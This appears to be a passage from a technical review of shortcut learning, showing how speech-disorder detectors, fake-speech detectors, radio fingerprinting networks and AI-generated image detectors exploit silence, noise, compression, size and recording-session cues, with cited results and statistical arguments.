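Accuracy was higher without speech in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The largest gaps were on TORGO, where speech representation learning identified 71.1% of speakers from their speech and 100% from their pauses.

The databases are small, so many of the gaps mean little. UA-Speech has 28 speakers, 15 of them patients, so each speaker accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Except for the MFCC result, every gap there is about one speaker or less. It matters more that most classifiers scored above 95% on audio that should contain no speech, when calling everyone a patient would score 54%. For TORGO, Schu and colleagues list 14 speakers, but their percentages fit 15. Either way, each speaker accounts for about 7 points, so the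 gap between 71.1% and 100% is about four speakers.

The wav2vec2 results are the exceptions. Without fine-tuning, the classifier performed close to chance in every test. Schu and colleagues expected this on the non-speech segments, because training on noisy speech should make wav2vec2's outputs less sensitive to noise. But the classifier did just as badly on speech, so it isn't an example of a system that ignores the noise and detects the disorder. The fine-tuned version learned the recording conditions in UA-Speech but not in TORGO, perhaps because TORGO had only about a ninth as much audio per speaker.

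The experiment shows that a classifier can identify the patients from the pauses alone. It is less clear how much a classifier relies on the pauses when it also has the speech, because the results for complete TORGO utterances are mixed. Speech representation learning probably did use the pauses, since its accuracy rose from 71.1% on speech to 91.1% on complete utterances. The MFCC classifier, however, scored 57.8% on complete utterances and 88.9% on pauses alone. High accuracy on the speech segments may not come from detecting dysarthria either, since background noise continues while a person is talking.

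Some of the evidence in the pauses could come from the patients themselves, because breathing differs between people and a recogniser that handles dysarthric speech poorly may leave faint speech in the "non-speech" segments. Such traces probably don't explain the perfect accuracy in both databases, but the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Schu and colleagues also did not separate the level of the noise from its type. In their example spectrograms, the patient's recording has extra noise mainly at low frequencies in UA-Speech and mainly at high frequencies in TORGO. A classifier could therefore have used the spectrum of the noise, whatever its strength. The results with sparsity features also suggest that classifiers could use more than level. Multiplying a recording by a constant leaves the shape of a distribution unchanged, so if those features were fitted with a separate parameter for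 scale, as is usual, they carry no information about absolute level. Classifiers using them still identified 96.4% and 93.3% of speakers from the pauses. The databases are thus a better example of noise disparity, which cross-augmentation targets, than of a pure difference in signal strength.

### Silence as a cue to fake speech

Research on fake speech has tested more directly whether detectors use a recording cue when speech is also available. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams build detectors to separate genuine recordings from "spoofed" ones, which are made by text-to-speech systems or by voice conversion (making a recording of one person sound like another). The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each clip a number, and a threshold on that number determines which clips count as fake. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the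 share of genuine clips rejected equals the share of fake clips accepted. Guessing gives an EER of 50%.

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that genuine clips in the ASVspoof 2019 database have much longer silences before and after the speech than most fake ones. The likely cause is that developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training data, because silences of arbitrary length make training harder. The finished systems then produce speech with little silence around it.

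Müller and colleagues trained a small network using only the duration of the silence at the start of each clip. It reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1%, which corresponds to about 85% accuracy. They then trained three larger networks on spectrograms of the audio. With complete clips, the EERs were between 5.9% and 8.3%. When they trimmed the silence, or gave the networks random 2.4-second slices that only sometimes included the opening silence, every EER was at least 19%, which is worse than the small network's.

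In another test, they trained a network on complete clips and trimmed only the test clips, which raised its EER from 7.4% to 35.3%. RawNet2, a detector that takes in the raw waveform and was an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, had an EER of 3.6%, which rose to 15.5% when it was retrained on trimmed clips. Elabid and Arar (2026) point out in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that the description of this test leaves unclear whether the test clips were trimmed as well.

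After trimming, one of the three larger networks had an EER of only 0.7% on the development set, which contains the same six kinds of fake as the training set. Its EER was 26.3% on the evaluation set, where 11 of the 13 kinds of fake are new. The network could still recognise the synthesis methods it had trained on without silence, but its apparent ability to recognise unfamiliar ones had depended on silence.

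### Can silence be real evidence?

Müller and colleagues accepted the content of silence as a legitimate cue, because a recorded silence contains faint background sounds and traces of the microphone that a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate perfectly. They objected only to the uneven duration of silence, which they wanted dataset builders to equalise between genuine and fake clips.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* that silence can help distinguish genuine speech from spoofed speech. Genuine pauses contain breathing, swallowing and the sound of lips meeting. Text-to-speech systems have trouble producing realistic pauses. Some generate silence without the usual background hiss, while others join pieces of recorded speech and leave brief clicks at the joins. Voice conversion starts from a genuine recording and keeps its pauses, but most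 methods alter the content of those pauses by processing them along with the speech.

Zhang and colleagues compared detectors that received different parts of each clip, to separate duration from content. The detector in the first row below uses only the proportion of the clip that is silent. The other rows show results from a convolutional network called SENet. A10 is a text-to-speech system, while A17, A18 and A19 are voice conversion systems. All figures are EERs in per cent.

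| Information used | A10 | A17 | A18 | A19 | All 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of silence | 0.4 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 18.2 |
| Silence only, speech masked | 0.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| Speech, with silence replaced by zeros | 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Complete clip | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The proportion of silence identifies A10 almost perfectly but is nearly useless for detecting voice conversion. With the speech masked, SENet still detected A18, a voice conversion system, with an EER of 6.2%, so it must have used something in the silence other than its total length. Replacing the silence with zeros, which preserves its length and position, tripled the overall EER. The increase was largest for the voice conversion systems, as one would expect if their altered pauses contain evidence of spoofing.

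These results support the argument about content, but they don't show that the evidence carries over to other synthesisers. System A19 leaves non-speech frames unchanged, so whatever cue SENet used in its silence may be a side effect of one implementation. Zhang and colleagues also tested their detectors on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, which contains more than 100 synthesis methods. Training on clips with zeros in place of silence slightly improved all three detectors there, with relative reductions in EER of 3.5% to 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors may overfit the silence in the training set.

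The duration cue is even less stable. In ASVspoof 2019, the two systems built on Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model, produced far less silence than genuine speakers. In another database that Zhang and colleagues examined, speech from Tacotron 2 had about as much silence as genuine speech. The duration of silence therefore depends on how the files were processed as well as how the speech was made, and a forger can change it by adding silence to a clip.

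Zhang and colleagues also removed every pause, including those between words, and retrained their detectors. The EER of a detector called AASIST rose from 1.6% to 21.0% on the evaluation set, and its performance on A10 was close to guessing. Error can thus rise after trimming because the detector had relied on a shortcut or because trimming removed real evidence and made the task harder, and retraining alone doesn't show which.

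### What later editions changed

The organisers of the 2021 challenge added test subsets with the non-speech intervals removed, without telling the participants. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the ten best systems did substantially worse on these subsets in the two tasks with synthetic or converted speech. Performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. Much like Müller and colleagues, the organisers held that the length of non-speech intervals should not serve as a cue, but their content might.

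A further analysis in the same paper shows the harm to genuine speakers. Participants had trained on ASVspoof 2019, but the deepfake task also included genuine recordings from two voice conversion challenges. With the same fake clips, the best system had an EER of 0.55% when the genuine clips came only from the 2019 source and 23.4% when they came from the 2018 voice conversion challenge. The proportion of non-speech alone could separate the genuine clips of these two sources with an EER of 11.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise genuine speech by the silences typical of one source. This explanation is plausible but was not tested directly, and the sources also differ in other ways.

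The next edition, ASVspoof 5, used a new database of crowdsourced recordings from about 2,000 speakers in varied acoustic conditions, compared with about 100 speakers and studio-quality sound before (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025, *ASVspoof 5*). The organisers also trimmed non-speech and normalised energy in the evaluation data (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*). The overview of the challenge results, *ASVspoof 5* (2026), reports that many of the 53 teams' systems performed well, though less so against adversarial attacks and neural compression. Because of the trimming, long opening silences can't explain those good results.

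However, the ASVspoof 5 training data still has the differences that the organisers removed from the evaluation data. Rubio and colleagues found that adding it to the 2019 training data made genuine and fake training clips easier to separate by their silences and by some measures of energy. A classifier trained on the combined data could therefore use signal strength as a shortcut, as well as silence.

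### Do recent detectors still use silence?

Detectors from 2026 still depend on silence when their training data contains the cue. In intervention experiments by Rubio and colleagues, adding silence to fake clips badly disrupted a detector built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech network, unless its training had included trimming. However, the detectors trained with trimming made more errors on the unmodified 2019 test. They generalised better to other databases, but their training also included added noise and simulated telephone transmission, so the improvement can't be attributed to trimming alone.

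Elabid and Arar isolated the effect of trimming more cleanly. They left WavLM, another pretrained speech network, unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of one of its 12 layers at a time. They trained with and without the silence at the ends of the clips, and tested each classifier both ways. The tests used ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. These are the EERs for the fourth layer, which earlier researchers had found to be the best:

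| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

On ASVspoof 2019, trimming the test clips raised the error of the classifier trained with silence by 6.3 points, and that of the classifier trained without it by 0.6 points. If trimming had just removed evidence that any detector needs, both classifiers should have become much worse. Across all 12 layers, trimming raised the error of the classifiers trained with silence by 6.3 to 19.9 points. Elabid and Arar had scaled every clip to the same peak level, which does not change the length of a silence.

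Trimming both sets of clips improved the result on In-the-Wild by about 3 points. With only 54 speakers in each class, the gain at the fourth layer could be due to chance, but it was clearer at several other layers. Choosing the classifier with the lowest error on the ASVspoof 2019 challenge test set would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on In-the-Wild. Researchers therefore continue to use test sets without the cue. For example, *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) includes the hidden subsets from 2021 in its experiments.

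Trimming at a fixed threshold doesn't remove the cue completely. Elabid and Arar counted the start of a clip as silent if it was more than 40 dB quieter than the loudest moment. After they trimmed these passages, a simple classifier could still use the remaining quiet to separate genuine from fake clips, with an equal error rate (EER) of about 33% to 36%, up from 19% to 23% before trimming.

Because of the threshold, measured silence also depends on background noise. A 40 dB threshold doesn't register a pause as silence if, for example, traffic noise makes it only 25 dB quieter than the speech. In ASVspoof 2019, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for genuine clips and 0.05 seconds for fake ones. On In-the-Wild, the order was reversed, at 0.00 seconds for genuine clips and 0.24 seconds for fake ones. When Elabid and Arar moved the threshold to 20 dB, the median amount they trimmed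 from genuine In-the-Wild clips rose from 0.01 to 0.71 seconds, slightly more than the 0.63 seconds they trimmed from fake ones. Some of the extra audio may have been quiet speech, but part of the apparent reversal probably reflects noisier backgrounds in the genuine clips, which would make it a difference in SNR as much as in silence.

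## What has been found in radio signals?

Networks that identify radio transmitters often depend on the recording session or the receiver as well as on the transmitter. In one experiment, accuracy was above 95% on the run used for training and below 25% on a run recorded a few minutes later. It is less clear how much signal strength contributes to such failures, because researchers usually equalise it before training.

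### How power can identify a transmitter

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small flaws in its hardware, which differ even between radios of the same model. For example, the oscillator that sets the frequency runs a little fast or slow, and the amplifier distorts signals in its own way. These flaws are hard to imitate, so a receiver could use them to check the identity of cheap devices that lack the computing power for cryptography.

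Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, describe the received signal y with this formula:

y = G(h ∗ F(x)) + n

Here x is the signal that a perfect transmitter would send, F is the effect of the transmitter's flaws, h is the effect of the path through the air (the channel), G is the effect of the receiver's hardware, and n is noise. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the signal, as reflections do. The network is meant to identify transmitters by F, but its only input is y. If each transmitter stays in its own place during recording, h also differs between transmitters and can identify them just as well.

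Received power is the simplest part of h. *Transmitter Classification With Supervised Deep Learning* (Morin, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a rough guide to which device is transmitting, as it was in the example of the two radios.

Researchers usually divide each signal by its RMS level. *Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa Using Spectrogram and CNN* (2021) already calls this step standard and justifies it by noting that received power depends on distance. *Multi-Channel Attentive Feature Fusion for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (2023) gives the same reason and adds that channel conditions also affect power. The practice is based on this reasoning rather than on comparisons of accuracy with and without the step.

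Morin and colleagues came close to such a comparison. They recorded 21 software-defined radios, which generate their signals largely in software, in a shielded room. In the first setting, every radio transmitted at the same fixed amplitude and nothing moved. In the second, the amplitude varied at random from packet to packet. In the third, a robot covered in metal sheets also drove around the room to change the reflections. A scheduler picked a radio at random every millisecond, so slow changes in the room affected all the radios alike.

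The network identified 99.9% of packets in the plain setting. The other settings were slightly harder to learn but made the networks more robust. When the team put a metal stool in the room, the network trained in the plain setting lost much of its accuracy, while the network trained with the robot lost little. Random amplitude reduced accuracy only slightly, so a network can identify these radios nearly as well without a reliable power cue. This doesn't show whether the network trained in the plain setting used power, because the fixed reflections also identified each radio.

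*Same Signal, Different Story* (Portner, Gringoli and colleagues, 2026) did measure the effect of removing receiver gain, but for a different task. Its network recognised activities such as walking and clapping from the way a person's body changed a Wi-Fi signal. A splitter delivered the same signal to eight receivers. After training on data from a receiver without automatic gain control, the network was less than 60% accurate on every other receiver and 20% accurate on one. Guessing among the eight categories would be about 12.5% accurate.

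In one experiment, accuracy fell when the receiver changed, mainly because of automatic gain control, which rescales the signal during recording. Removing the gain and standardising each feature recovered up to 75% of the lost accuracy. Changes in level can therefore reduce a radio classifier's accuracy, but in this experiment the level was unrelated to the class.

### What remains after power is equalised

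Dreifuerst, Graff and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Radio Fingerprinting with Neural Networks*, used recordings of 16 radios of the same model at 11 distances between 2 and 62 feet (0.6 and 19 metres) from the receiver. Each radio had two runs of about 0.4 seconds at each distance. They normalised every window of 256 samples, which removed any visible difference in amplitude between distances. A network could still classify the distance with over 98% accuracy.

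They attribute this to traces of the channel, such as scattering and fading. SNR may also have helped, since rescaling doesn't change it and received power in open space is about 30 dB lower at 62 feet than at 2 feet. There were only two runs per radio at each distance, so the network may also have recognised individual runs.

Dreifuerst and colleagues then identified the radios in two steps, first estimating the distance and then applying a network trained for that distance. This system's accuracy fell from over 95% to under 25% on the second run. Further training on both runs raised the overall accuracy to 88%, but left no unseen run to test the system on.

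Researchers have mostly blamed such failures on changes in the channel. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, found that switching the radios off and on can also cause them. They connected six transmitters to a receiver by cable, one at a time, so that nothing could change in the air. Accuracy on later recordings was about 100% when they left the radios on and about 50% when they switched them off and on again between training and test. The receiver's software included automatic gain control, which evens out the signal level, so a change in signal strength is unlikely to explain the drop.

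The receiver also matters. Shen and colleagues used 20 receivers to record ten devices that transmit with LoRa, a low-power radio technology for sensors. They always placed the devices one metre from the receiver with nothing in between, and divided every signal by its RMS level. With a cheap receiver, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points the day after training and stayed low for the next two days. Accuracy hardly changed with a better receiver, so they suspect that the cheap receiver's hardware had drifted. When they trained on one receiver and tested on another, accuracy fell even further, to as low as 20%.

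Networks still lose much of their accuracy on a new receiver after a correction for the channel, as Zhao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) point out in *GAN-RXA*. Including several receivers in the training data works better. Shen and colleagues trained a network on data from five models of receiver. They also trained a second network to identify the receiver from the first network's features, and adjusted the first network to make this harder. Accuracy then exceeded 75% on all 20 receivers, and 95% on all except the cheapest model.

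Such failures can be avoided, at least in part. In *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on pairs of signals from the same device captured by two receivers, and added simulated changes in the channel. They reached over 90% accuracy in a changing environment without a direct line of sight. However, the survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) found that most studies still assume the receiver is the same in training and in use.

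### One session per device

Fingerprinting datasets usually make it easy to confuse a device with its recording. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that each file contains signals from one known transmitter and has its own channel conditions. A network can therefore get every label right by sorting the files by channel alone.

Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, examined recordings of 122 Wi-Fi radios of the same model. A classifier tested on randomly chosen packets identified the right radio 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing. Han does not credit this to the hardware alone, because each radio was recorded in only one session and no analysis of these recordings can separate the effects of the hardware from those of the session. Han had also excluded a 123rd radio, which a classifier could have identified by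 length alone because its recorded snippets were 448 samples long and all the others were 288.

Testing a classifier on devices left out of training doesn't always separate the effects of hardware from those of recording conditions. Han used WiSig, a large Wi-Fi dataset, to test whether radios of the same hardware generation share a recognisable signature. The classifier scored higher on the real generations than on any of 999 random groupings of the same sizes, even for radios it had never seen. But radios of different generations were often in different parts of the test site, so the shared signature could come from location.

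*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset designed to separate these effects. It contains radar pulses from 12 radios bought in one batch. Four receiver channels recorded the pulses in three sessions over two days. The team heated the radios on a hot plate before the last session. Attenuators keep the SNR roughly equal across the four channels.

White and colleagues trained a network that reached a macro-F1 above 0.98 at an SNR of 25 dB. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of examples assigned to the class that belong there and the share of the class's examples that the classifier found. They trained and tested the network within a single session, in which each radio had only one recording for each type of pulse. They leave tests across sessions to future work, so the score could still reflect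 differences between the recordings rather than between the radios.

### Modulation classifiers and the simulated channel

Shortcuts also occur in simulated data, which involves no real rooms or receivers. In *Synthetic Wireless Signal Generation for Neural Network Algorithms*, Burns, Martin and colleagues trained networks to recognise four types of modulation, which is the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave, for example by shifting its phase. They generated the signals in GNU Radio, a free software toolkit, and passed them through its channel model, which can add noise, frequency errors and reflections. The networks were over 95% accurate and remained highly accurate at an SNR of −40 dB, where the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal.

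This result cannot come from the signal itself. By Shannon's formula for white noise, one complex sample at −40 dB carries at most about 0.00014 bits of information about the signal (log₂(1 + 0.0001)). A thousand samples carry at most about 0.14 bits, but reliably telling four equally common classes apart takes nearly 2 bits.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the channel model with plain random noise. Accuracy at −40 dB fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. They conclude that the networks had recognised the modulation by distortions from the simulated channel, though they did not establish which distortions or why these differed between classes. The SNR was the same for every class, so it could not have been the cue.

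The simulator also matters when SNR is equal. At 0 dB, one of Burns and colleagues' networks scored 99% on signals from GNU Radio and 42% on signals from MATLAB, another program. They suggest that the GNU Radio signals moved more smoothly from one symbol to the next. A dataset that took some classes from one program and some from the other could therefore contain a shortcut even if every signal had the same power and SNR.

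### Recording identity in the DroneRF dataset

A classifier can also use a combination of many small peculiarities in a recording, including its signal strength. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) studied this problem in systems that identify drones by the radio link to their operators. Researchers often report accuracies above 95% for these systems. Their datasets typically contain a few long recordings cut into short segments. If researchers split the segments at random, pieces of the same recording end up in both the training set and the test set.

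Shulman models each segment as a list of d measurements:

x = m + ν + ε

The term m depends on the class, and only its first measurement differs between the two classes, by an amount Δ. The term ν is the recording's nuisance, a random offset with standard deviation λ in each of the other d − 1 measurements. It represents effects such as the channel and the day's background interference, and it is the same for all segments of a recording and unrelated to the class. The term ε is noise with standard deviation σ that varies from segment to segment.

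Only the first measurement helps classify a new recording, so the best possible accuracy is Φ(Δ/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With Δ = 0.77σ, this is 65%.

A random split allows much higher scores. If λ is much larger than σ, the segments of each recording form a tight cluster. A classifier then only has to separate the clusters by class, even though their positions are random. For N such clusters in p dimensions, a theorem by the mathematician Thomas Cover gives the probability that a linear rule can do this:

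C(N, p) = Σ (N − 1 choose k) / 2^(N−1), summed over k from 0 to p − 1

The probability that a linear rule can separate N clusters in p dimensions is 1 when N is no larger than p, and ½ when N = 2p. With R recordings per class and d measurements, N is 2R and p is d − 1. Eight recordings per class and 20 measurements therefore give 16 clusters in 19 dimensions, which a linear rule can always separate. Shulman estimates that this separability ends at about 2R = d, but by the formula the probability is still 86% with 16 recordings per class and falls to 50% with 19.

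Shulman simulated this case with 50 segments per recording and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The table shows the forest's average accuracy over ten simulated datasets, each with eight recordings per class.

| Nuisance λ (with σ = 1) | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
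| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 49.2% |

With strong nuisance, the random forest appeared perfect but did no better than guessing on unseen recordings, where 65% accuracy was attainable. The nuisance made the test misleading and also made the classifier worse, because 16 recordings are too few to reveal one weak but consistent difference among 19 large random ones. With λ = 2 and 32 recordings per class, accuracy was still 97% on the random split but only 54% on unseen recordings. A linear rule could almost never separate that many clusters, but a random forest is not limited to linear rules.

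The real dataset, DroneRF, has even fewer recordings. Two receivers captured the lower and upper halves of the radio band at the same time, so Shulman merged the files that came from the same flight. This left four recordings of the AR drone, four of the Bebop, one of a third drone and one with no drone. Only the AR and Bebop had enough recordings to hold out whole ones for testing.

A random forest distinguished AR from Bebop with a macro-F1 of 0.74 when Shulman split the segments at random. The score fell to 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when he held out each recording in turn. A separate breakdown in the paper gives 0.52 for held-out recordings and 0.53 when the two halves of a flight count as separate recordings. Almost all of the inflation therefore came from having segments of the same file in both the training and test sets.

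The AUC for detecting whether a drone was present fell only slightly under the stricter test, from 0.985 to 0.978. But all the drone-free segments came from one recording, so the classifier could still score well by recognising that recording.

The scores for AR and Bebop are uncertain. Shulman's 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.47 comes from resampling segments, which understates the uncertainty when there are only eight recordings. Holding out an AR recording also leaves three AR and four Bebop recordings for training, which may bias the classifier towards Bebop, the wrong answer. The fall from 0.74 shows that the higher score was not evidence that the classifier recognised the drones, but they may still be distinguishable, since seven recordings may be too few to learn the difference.

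The nuisance variable in this study is the identity of the recording, and signal strength is only one part of that identity. The classifier's inputs included the power in each frequency band, so it could have used signal strength, but Shulman did not test this separately. He recommends always splitting data by recording and reporting the resulting score alongside the score from a random split, because the difference estimates how much random splitting inflates the score. Splitting by recording is impossible when a dataset comes as ready-cut segments with no record of their origin.

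### How few recordings create links by chance

In a dataset this small, signal strength can predict the class by chance. Suppose the receiver's gain takes a random value in each recording, regardless of class. With n recordings in each of two classes, when the recordings are ranked by gain, the classes can appear in (2n choose n) equally likely orders. In two of those orders, every recording of one class ranks above every recording of the other. The probability of perfect separation is therefore 2/(2n choose n), which is 1/3 with two recordings per class and 1/35 with four.

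Gain is one of many properties that vary between recordings. With ten independent properties and four recordings per class, the probability that at least one property separates the classes perfectly is 1 − (34/35)¹⁰, or about 25%. With two recordings per class it is 98%, and with eight it is about 0.2%. A network can also combine properties, and a weighted sum of eight irrelevant properties can always separate eight recordings, by Cover's formula.

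Splitting the data by recording doesn't reveal a chance link between gain and class. If all four AR recordings happen to have a higher gain than all four Bebop recordings, a threshold halfway between the two groups will classify at least six of the eight correctly when each is held out in turn. Detecting the link requires new recordings in which gain and class vary independently.

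## What has been found in images?

Detectors of AI-generated images have often learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size, because the real and generated images in their training data differed in both. When researchers matched these two properties in part of the GenImage dataset, the average accuracy of one type of detector rose from about 72% to 83%. General-purpose image networks also pick up traces of compression and camera type. How much these traces interfere with recognition depends on how the network was trained. There is much less evidence on overall brightness.

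### Brightness, noise, compression and size

The formula for the power of a recording also works for an image, with pixel values in place of samples. The result then splits into two parts:

P = μ² + σ²

Here μ is the mean pixel value, or brightness, and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, a common measure of contrast. Brightness should be an even easier cue than loudness, because a network can compute it with a single weighted sum of the pixels, while measuring the power of a waveform takes more than a weighted sum of its samples.

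Noise in a photograph comes partly from the light itself. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √n, so the pixel's SNR is n²/n = n, and halving the light lowers the SNR by 3 dB. A higher ISO setting, which amplifies the sensor's output, restores the brightness but not the SNR.

JPEG compression changes fine detail, unlike PNG, which preserves every pixel exactly. It splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 4, a pattern of strength 7 is decoded as 8, and with a step of 20 it disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so they remove more faint detail and noise, and leave rounding errors behind.

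Image size matters because most networks need inputs of a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel square to 224 pixels merges about 21 pixels into each new one. If the software averages them, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls by about 13 dB. For a 256-pixel square, the reduction is only about 1 dB. Two classes whose images had different original sizes can therefore reach the network with different noise levels.

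### Cues planted in the training images

Researchers have planted cues in images to see which networks use them. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the training images, at a position that depended on the class. They used four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

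They compared three architectures. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, a convolutional network scans the image with small filters, and a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates the patches to each other. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the squares. Without the squares, it was much lower on all four datasets, although a square covers only about 2% of an MNIST image. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Larger training steps and longer training both increased the drop in accuracy.

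The square's position always matched the class, so the training data had no exceptions to push the networks towards the intended feature. On a dark background, the square also adds roughly the same amount of light wherever it is, so it is a cue about position, not signal strength. In a later version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (2026), Suhail, Goel and Sethi also altered the pixel intensity of one region according to class. However, they compared architectures only on the position marks, so the comparison doesn't show how readily each architecture uses intensity.

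The later version is also inconsistent about positional encodings, the numbers that encode each patch's position for a vision transformer. According to its results section, transformers with these encodings relied on the squares most, and those without them behaved much more like convolutional networks. But according to its abstract, transformers without the encodings were the worst. The results section is more plausible, since a transformer without positional information has little means of locating a square.

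Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, planted a compression cue. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, varying only the compression. They then compressed test images at a range of qualities and measured the change in each detector's estimated probability that an image is generated.

| Training images | Mean change, real images | Mean change, generated images | Overall bias |
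|---|---|---|---|
| Random JPEG quality in both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Real at quality 80, generated uncompressed | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Real uncompressed, generated at quality 80 | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

The overall bias is the absolute value of the sum of the two changes at each quality, averaged over the qualities, and ranges from 0 to 2. If compression only makes a detector less certain, the scores of both classes move towards 0.5 and the changes cancel. In the second and third rows they add up instead, because compression pushed real and generated images towards the same answer. The usual robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and measures accuracy, gave similar results for these two detectors even though their biases were opposite.

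In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) added a weaker cue to a much larger task. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. About 45 classes shared each setting, so even if every image had its class's setting, the setting alone would identify the right class only about 2% of the time.

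ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, used the cue anyway. On test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, its accuracy rose with the strength of the link between compression and class. On the original test images, weak links made no noticeable difference to accuracy, but strong ones lowered it. The network's internal features also became more informative about resizing, camera maker and aperture, none of which had a planted link to the class. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general.

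When each training image was recompressed with random settings, the network's features carried almost no information about compression, less than those of a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that compression and class are already linked in ImageNet. But random recompression also trains a network to ignore compression, which may explain part of the difference.

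### Compression and size in GenImage

GenImage is a widely used dataset for training and testing detectors of generated images. It combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Seven are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. The eighth, BigGAN, is an older type. Researchers usually train a detector on images from one generator and test it on all eight.

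Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, pointed out two differences between the classes that are unrelated to how a generator works. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly of quality 96, while the generated images are uncompressed PNG files. The photographs also vary in size, while each generator produces square images of a single size, from 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024 for Midjourney. Five other datasets they examined had similar differences in compression.

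The first experiment tested whether detectors used the compression. ResNet-50 detectors were trained on the original data and then tested on compressed images. At quality 95, where the compression is barely visible, average accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. Almost all the errors were generated images that the detectors classified as real. This could mean that the detectors treated compression as a sign of a real photograph, or that compression had destroyed the traces of the generator.

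A second test separated the two explanations. Grommelt and colleagues tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on uncompressed photographs of faces from another dataset, FFHQ. It correctly classified 80.5% of them as real, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and 100% after compression at quality 60. Real photographs contain no generator traces that compression could destroy, so the detector must have responded to the compression itself.

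To test the effect of size, they ran the detectors on photographs of different dimensions. They first had to retrain the detectors on equally compressed images, because the original ones recognised nearly every photograph by its JPEG traces. The retrained BigGAN detector failed mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, close to the 128-pixel side of BigGAN's images. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, and Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images are about as large as most of the photographs. Some size ranges contained few photographs, so the trends are more reliable than the individual figures.

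### What matching changed

Grommelt and colleagues corrected for compression by training only on photographs of quality 96 and on generated images that they had compressed to the same quality. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations of training and test generators.

| JPEG quality of test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained with matched compression |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
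| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching helped most when compression was light. At quality 60, the matched detectors were still not much better than guessing, probably because compression that strong removes generator traces.

A common alternative is to compress training images of both classes at random qualities. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this reduces the difference between the classes without removing it, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated images once, and a second compression leaves further traces.

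They then also matched image size for the three generators with 512-pixel images. They kept only photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each ImageNet class. Although this reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

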